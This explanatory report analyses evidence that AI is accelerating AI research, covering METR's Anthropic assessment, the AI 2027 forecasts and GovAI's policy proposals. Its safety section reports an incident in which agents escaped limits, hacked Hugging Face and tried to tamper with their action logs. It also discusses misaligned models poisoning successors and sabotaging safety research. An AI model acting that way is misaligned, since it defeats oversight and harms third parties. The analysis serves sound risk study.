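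Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Some of the disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution, because the extra chips may have been worth buying only because of AI. The objection still matters for an explosion based on software alone, which has to work without extra chips.

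Outsiders can't settle either dispute. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could speed up other AI developers. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

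There is therefore fairly good public evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster, but much weaker evidence about why. METR had no financial stake in the answer, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Still, anyone who accepts the 80% figure is relying on METR's judgement.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, labour uplift must be well above 2. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how large it is. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The inference goes like this:

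1. Capabilities are improving twice as fast, while training compute grows at its old rate. Software must therefore be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Software progress needs experiment compute as well as labour. If the two are equally important and only labour has increased, labour uplift is the square of the software multiplier, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so it takes more and more labour to keep going at the new pace. After several months, the uplift may have to be about 10.

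The arithmetic of the first step is correct. For total progress to double, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast if software used to supply two-thirds of the total, or three times as fast if it used to supply half. If AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration, these figures fall to 2.2 and 2.6, which are still within Cotra's range.

The step also assumes that a point on the index always stands for the same amount of effective compute, which is less certain. The trend line on METR's chart rises by 29 points a year after October 2025, which implies about 15 a year before. Economists have a rough rule that each point on Epoch AI's index takes 15% more effective compute. If the same rule holds for Anthropic's version, effective compute used to grow about 8-fold a year and now grows about 58-fold. If training compute tripled each year throughout, software efficiency would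 then have gone from nearly tripling each year to growing 19-fold.

Nineteenfold is almost twice the highest published estimate given earlier. Anthropic may be improving its methods that quickly, or points on its index may have become easier to gain. The company's own estimates of algorithmic progress would help distinguish between these explanations, but METR, which saw them, couldn't publish them.

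Cotra's second step depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, and on whether compute for experiments also grew faster than before. The table uses the same software multipliers with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Labour uplift if software goes 2x as fast | 2.5x | 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: labour and compute equally important | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour slightly more important (exponent 0.55) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
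| Labour a poor substitute for compute (ρ = −0.4) | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| Experiment compute boosted as much as labour | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

If people who believe in a severe compute bottleneck accept that AI doubled Anthropic's progress without extra experiment compute, they also have to accept the odd conclusion that AI sped up researchers even more than Cotra thinks (third row). It would be more natural for them to conclude that much of the faster progress came from extra chips (bottom row).

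The third step is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a company's software normally triples in efficiency each year, and research gets harder in proportion. After three months at 2.5 times the normal pace, the software is 1.5 times as efficient as it would have been, so the company needs 1.5 times as much research effort to hold that pace. If labour supplies half of that effort and compute can't grow any faster, labour has to make up the whole difference, and the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 14. After six months it is over 30.

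Hardly anyone at Anthropic would claim an uplift of 30x. In informal polls in October, staff put their average speed-up with the best internal model at about 12x. Cotra takes this as support for a figure near 10x, but METR regards the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji on Slack. If the true figure is about 12x or lower, then either AI has been responsible for the full acceleration for only a few months, or ideas run out more slowly than in the example, or extra compute contributed to the acceleration.

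The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more than any of this. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, Cotra's first two steps give a labour uplift of 2.1 to 2.6, even if AI caused all of the gain. If it is 3 times as fast, they give 16 to 25. Uplifts of 4 and 10 are both reasonable readings of METR's central figure, and either would be surprising by the standards of early 2026. In the spring, Todd reported estimates of about 1.6x for labour, enough to speed up overall progress by about 1.2x.

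### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In its August 2026 risk report, which Brinsa quotes, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to detect further improvement.

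METR also read the private version, which put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. According to Brinsa, METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had given the figure as about two instead of below two.

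The public sentence may well have been true. METR's November figures imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, with other causes making up the rest of the speed-up. But a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3x, and could not have known that Anthropic thought 2x plausible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

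### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI is speeding up research this much inside Anthropic, some sign of it might be visible elsewhere. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for one in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They had AI agents collect every public record of discoveries they could find in three fields, and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026.

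The pace of AI progress changed most in cybersecurity. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Disclosures for the file-transfer program cURL rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, though most of the 36 were minor. Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited grew much more slowly than the number disclosed, but exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

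Mathematics had accelerated somewhat. The number of combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but nobody knows how valuable the extra papers are. Cunningham and Rush counted three problems on well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence. The evidence became much stronger that autumn, when an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem.

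The third field, algorithms, is the closest to AI research, and none of the seven records examined shows clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and that rate hasn't changed recently. AI contributed five improvements to the NanoGPT contest, a fairly small share of the total. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which isn't unusual compared with earlier records.

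Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since researchers had reported AI systems that very cheaply beat the best known results on several optimisation problems. One possible explanation is that companies have paid for a great deal of AI bug-hunting, while a contest to train a tiny model attracts little spending. Another is that a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier language models, so outsiders may be working with a weaker research assistant than the company has.

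A flat public record therefore doesn't contradict METR's November result, but it limits how far anyone can generalise from it. The records also end in August, before the strongest internal models arrived. If AI makes algorithm research several times faster for anyone who pays for enough of it, results from these contests should start to show the speedup before long.

### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

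Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published six weeks before METR's assessment, made the fullest sceptical case from public data. Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarizes the case against a rapid one in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

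METR's evidence shows that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, which answers the last point for that company. The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models that weren't in any data Naam could have used in September. The evidence is less decisive for the industry as a whole, because an acceleration of 1.4x is modest and different methods of analysis could change that figure.

The evidence doesn't answer the point about short tasks, and Naam has since argued it more strongly. METR's best-known measure of AI is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares estimates of this horizon with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. Extending the benchmark trend to the best models of September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success.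 Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

AI may still be useful for jobs longer than the 12-minute horizon. Some real requests are vague or impossible, which lowers the success rate at every length. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that says its progress may soon double because of AI.

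Short horizons are also compatible with METR's result, because AI can make researchers much faster by doing hundreds of short jobs for them. METR's account is mainly about that kind of help. Naam's point is a better objection to the next step of the argument, where AI takes over a researcher's whole job.

The points about diminishing returns and rising costs also still hold. Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Both findings can be right, because a company can pay more for each improvement and still get improvements faster if its budget grows quickly enough. For an explosion to happen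 without added chips, each improvement would have to speed up research enough to offset the extra work needed for the next one.

Cotra's figure lets us check how much stronger the loop now looks. By the economists' rough threshold from earlier, each one-point gain on the index must make research about 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself on fixed chips and staff. Suppose AI raised labour uplift from 1 to 10 during the last year, while Anthropic's index rose 29 points. If labour supplies half of research effort, research productivity rose by an average of about 4% per point, so the loop is still three or four times too weak. Even if past software progress was fast enough to lower the threshold to 7%, that average falls short.

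Cotra's reading of METR's result therefore narrows Naam's gap but doesn't close it. However, the calculation averages over a year, and most of the uplift may have come in the last few months, so the uplift from the latest models could be well above the average. Cotra expects researchers' speed-up to keep growing as the models improve, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

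## How the forecasts put dates on the argument

AI 2027 separately forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods for the first forecast, and both start from measurements by METR.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and checks which ones an AI can do. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, meaning it succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. In AI 2027's timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

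Jurkovic and Lifland also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 15-minute horizon has to double about ten times to reach Jurkovic's figure and about 16 times to reach Lifland's.

The last choice was the shape of the curve. Each forecaster gave a 40% to 50% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and about the same chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows when each curve reaches the target, starting in March 2025 and ignoring any help from AI.

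| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | Late 2028 |

On the superexponential curve, the choice of target hardly matters, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. An AI therefore passes every possible target by the end of 2028.

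The forecasters added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way. Both forecasters got a median date in 2027.

### Starting from a benchmark

The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also built. A program scores the answers, and people had up to eight hours for each task. The forecasters expected AI to match the best humans on these tasks in about 2026, though they allowed for a much later date. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

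| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
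| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

With speed-ups from AI included, the median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Adjusting for things outside the model, such as politics and the economy, moved these dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the later date in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. The biggest disagreement was about work without quick feedback. Companies train AI on tasks that a program or a person can check, and if a task takes people six months, producing or checking good examples of it may take about as long. Schwarz also doubted that the price of running AI would keep falling 50-fold a year, and expected large teams of agents to have trouble deciding who should do what.

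Later evidence partly supports Schwarz on feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be only about four times longer. But the author took the larger gap as a reason to expect faster progress that year, because AI was proving more useful at a given level of ability.

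### From the coder to superintelligence

For the second part of the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI or extra chips. They then divided that time by the software multiplier.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that humans would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI makes software progress 25 times as fast, that falls to about nine months. The forecast estimates that the next step, to superintelligence, would take humans 95 years, or under five months at 250 times the speed.

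| Step | Human-only time, with 80% interval | Multiplier at the start | Time with AI | Same interval after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 10 months | 4 months to 2 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 9 months | 1 month to 15 years |
| To superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | Under 5 months | 4 days to 4,000 years |

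The first row leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. In the simulation, the multiplier also rises during each step, which shortens the first two steps to about four months each. If the coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but AI 2027's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The human-only times are guesses. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined several cases. If the coder only needed practice on research tasks, people might take two years to build the training environments. If it needed much more computing power or a new scientific idea, they might take about five years. They settled on an estimate of four years, used it to work out roughly how fast research gets harder, and estimated the later steps from that rate. An error in the first guess therefore affects the rest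 of the forecast.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast for the superhuman coder. The forecasters replied in December with AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

One of titotal's main points was that many different curves fit the time-horizon data but give very different forecasts. The two curves in the first table are an example. After one year, the constant doubling time gives a horizon of 1.6 hours and the superexponential curve gives 1.9 hours, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. Yet the two curves reach a ten-year horizon three years apart.

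The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, but they defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. One reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Another is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. An AI that can do a 1,000-year task probably needs few new skills to do a 2,000-year one, but going from one minute to two may take quite different skills.

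The first reason shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point, if such an AI is possible. The forecast depends on the curve bending before the superhuman coder arrives, which the first reason doesn't show.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fit the past badly. This was largely due to a bug. With Lifland's settings, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made software progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median date back by about nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons better and the constant doubling time fit them worse, though the forecasters admitted that the good fit was luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing.

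After fixes for everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, Lifland's median under the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless before it pays off, whether or not they put a number on the chance. That is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't make a complicated model better than a simple one.

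### A new model and a new measure

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It simulates all three stages together: the automation of coding, the automation of research taste, and the intelligence explosion. Unlike the old takeoff forecast, it accounts for companies continuing to buy chips.

With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About three of those five years came from the changes described earlier: smaller speed-ups from early AI, diminishing returns and limited experiment compute. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added about a year, as did new estimates of the time-horizon trend.

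The new model still depended heavily on the shape of that trend. AI Futures Project reported that replacing the superexponential curve with a constant doubling time made Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder five years later, 2034. If that doubling time was four months, as recent data suggested, the date was 2030.

Kokotajlo already wanted to replace time horizons with coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes engineers at coding, but there wasn't enough data. In February 2026, a METR researcher building a simpler forecast also suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined and that even rough estimates of uplift would be more informative. In August, the forecasters switched to giving uplift the most weight.

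The simplest version of the new method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain is the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the forecast for the automated coder in May 2028.

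Some of these numbers matter more than others:

| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 instead of 20 | Late summer 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic staff suggest | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |

Forecasting from uplift improves on forecasting from time horizons, where plausible targets ran from a month to over a thousand years. Raising the uplift target by more than half delays the date by only a few months. But the method depends on knowing today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and much of the evidence for both comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity.

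The August model also included a third method, which extrapolates the relationship between AI companies' revenue and the ability of their models. With Kokotajlo's numbers, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because the same person chose the numbers for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

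### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The table shows how the medians of the group's two longest-serving forecasters moved. From August 2026, the dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model with less help from early AI |
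| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as methods |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo also changed his mind between the forecasts in the first two rows. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 because of events since AI 2027 was published.

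In April 2026, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. AI Futures Project also pointed to the rapid growth of Claude Code, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

In August Lifland expected an automated coder in 2030, and by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, his timeline shortened by more than the three years between those dates.

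Newspapers made the December change look larger than it was. AI Futures Project explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian* and others had compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the new medians. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 12%, and all later years 32% together. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. If the forecaster later reports only the median, readers may think the forecast has moved back three years when it hasn't changed.

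### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. They found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. In August the group estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

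The average combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, because the forecasters had drawn that curve incorrectly.

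In the scenario, China also brings its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026. The group says this doesn't seem to have happened.

AI's boost to AI research, the measure closest to the argument for an explosion, fell furthest short of the forecast. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the forecasters' own estimate this boost was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that most of the 65% came from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The 17% was low partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is harder to dismiss as a benchmark effect.

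By November, however, METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up on the same measure, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly during 2026, or the earlier estimates were too low, or METR's estimate is too high.

### The November methods

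The group published its new forecast five days after METR's report and warned that it might contain errors. It used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much each capability point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
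| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The first method runs the August model many times and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, AI usually already has the research taste of a median researcher and goes on to speed up its own development. If the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because this excludes many of the fastest runs, in which the speed-up was lower in May and grew more quickly.

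Filtering a model this way makes sense if the model is right and only its settings are uncertain. It is less convincing when hardly any of the runs predicted the new evidence, since that may mean something is wrong with the model itself.

The simpler methods don't rely on the whole model, and some are cautious in one respect because they ignore further acceleration. But most of them use either Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they could all agree and still be wrong if those figures are misleading. METR said that a total speed-up of 1.3 wouldn't be surprising. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.2, the same as the forecasters' figure for May.

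### Other forecasters in late 2026

Patel expects superintelligence in 2030, and Erdil gives a 20% chance of a fast explosion before 2029. Both forecasts are more cautious than Kokotajlo's. METR's simpler model, from February 2026, predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated by about 2032. It came out before most of the year's acceleration, so its author might now choose an earlier date.

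Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written well before METR's assessment, put the chance of this at around 6%. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires much more than coding ability, so someone can doubt the prediction and still expect rapid progress in coding.

Naam's 133-fold gap between benchmark time horizons and those for real work at OpenAI implies later dates. Redwood Research thinks the gap is only twofold or threefold for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If time horizons double every four months, a threefold gap takes about six months to close, while a 133-fold gap takes more than two years. This disagreement alone could explain much of the difference between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2029.

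### What the revisions say about the method

The changes in both directions are partly a good sign, because a group that moved its dates in the same direction every year should have anticipated the next change and made it already. AI Futures Project moved its dates later when it found mistakes and earlier when AI improved faster than it expected. It also published its settings and its bugs, which let other people check the work.

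The size of the changes is more worrying. The group said its December 2025 revision came more from improving the model than from new evidence about AI. The model could therefore be wrong by several years even with perfect data. Lifland's forecast moved by more than two years in November 2026 because of new evidence, but that evidence was a single report about one company.

The wide ranges have held up better than the medians. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave 80% intervals for an automated coder, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. An automated coder in the second half of 2027 would fall near the early end of that interval. But almost any outcome would fall somewhere inside it, so the interval reflects the uncertainty but isn't much help to someone planning the next two years.

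Agreement between methods also turned out to be weak evidence that a forecast is right. In August, Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, but the group had to revise its forecasts sharply within three months. The dates from the November methods are about as close together, and those methods share more of their data.

Other approaches have had similar trouble. Davidson's earlier model of AI progress originally gave 2040 for AI that could do almost everything, and newer data moved that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the first should make the second possible.

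## Why a fast intelligence explosion would be dangerous and what has been done about it

AI could end up with goals its developers didn't intend, or help people do terrible things, even if it improved slowly. Rapid improvement makes these dangers harder to deal with, because people need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

### How speed becomes a danger

Suppose a company takes six months to develop each new model, and its safety team needs three months to find and fix a misaligned goal, one the developers didn't intend. The team can finish before the model has done much to help train its successor. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a new model arrives every 18 days, and the company has trained five more by the time the team is done.

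Each of those five may have helped train the next. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could "poison" the development of its successors. For instance, it might choose training data that gives them its own goal, so fixing the original model would no longer solve the problem.

People would also struggle to check the work. The superhuman coders in the earlier example finish 30,000 jobs an hour. If the company's 200 research engineers did nothing but review those jobs, they would have 24 seconds for each. They could have other AI systems review the work, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. People who stop doing research also gradually lose the expertise to spot mistakes in it.

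An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how agents can get around their limits. About 1,200 agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A company that automated its research would probably have to give its agents much wider access than these were meant to have.

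Outsiders might not know how capable the newest AI was, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. If a company waited three months to release each model while progress went ten times as fast as today, its newest public model would be behind its best internal one by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies have to report.

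Theft would also matter more. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Someone who stole an automated researcher's weights could use them to build better models, limited mainly by how many chips they had. Research methods may be even easier to steal, since a few pages can describe a better way to train a model. Even if research became ten times as fast, a company couldn't improve its security at the same rate if that meant replacing hardware and changing how its staff work.

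A three-month lead would also matter much more than it does now. Chan and colleagues think that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. Automation could also make it easier to seize power within a country. Today that requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but a government that had automated their jobs would need the consent of far fewer people. Better security against theft could make this worse, because fewer people would have access to the strongest AI.

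### Whether safety research could keep up

The AI workforce that speeds up capabilities could also work on safety. In the example, the safety team has 18 days to do three months of work, so AI would have to make the team five times as fast. That is less than the tenfold speed-up in capabilities because the team originally needed only three of the six months it had. If finding the flaw normally took all six months, safety research would also have to speed up tenfold. It would have to speed up even more if smarter models were better at hiding their flaws.

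Whether that is realistic depends partly on how easily AI can learn to do safety research. Anthropic's agents have done very well on one safety problem, but mainly with small models. AI may learn safety research later than capabilities research because it is harder to score. The company would also have to devote enough of its chips and AI labour to safety while its competitors might be devoting theirs to capabilities.

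A harder problem is whether the company can trust the AI's safety research. A misaligned AI might do that research badly on purpose, and the company would be relying on the same research to detect the misalignment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may by then produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be able to manipulate it. One possible safeguard is to have a weaker, already trusted model examine each stronger one, but that only works if the company waits for the examination to finish before using the stronger model.

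In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) is much less hopeful. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

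### What GovAI's paper asks of governments

Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and his colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote much of the earlier analysis of software intelligence explosions, so the paper isn't an independent check on that work.

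The paper calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary and mixed, but consistent with one happening. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, while frontier companies now employ thousands. If the returns to software research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

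That calculation leaves out possible limits such as the compute needed for experiments and the time long training runs take. According to the paper, AI's contribution to research was still too small to set off an intelligence explosion but was getting close. The paper was written more than a month before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled.

They worry about loss of control of AI and concentration of power, and also that threats could develop faster than defences. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up attack and defence about equally. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

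Chan and colleagues want governments to first find out what is happening inside AI companies. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These figures would also help settle several of the disputes about compute and diminishing returns. Auditors could work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

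The authors also want governments to develop ways of slowing automated research before they need them, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. Options include a speed limit on capabilities, secure facilities cut off from the internet, and a way to shut down particular research projects in data centres. Countries would need ways to check that others were keeping to any agreement. The authors also want governments to make emergency plans and ensure that courts, legislatures and citizens have AI good enough to detect when officials misuse theirs.

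The paper warns that a badly designed law granting such powers could let a government slow down every AI company except its favourite. It also gives reasons why a fast intelligence explosion might be less dangerous than feared. AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give people some warning. Even a general superintelligence would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains.

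### The thresholds companies have set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said how much automation of AI research would call for stronger safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the other two companies' 2025 frameworks, which may have changed since.

| Company | Test based on what AI can do | Test based on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation |
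| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower level: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Higher level: a superhuman research scientist | Higher level only: a new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Progress is substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

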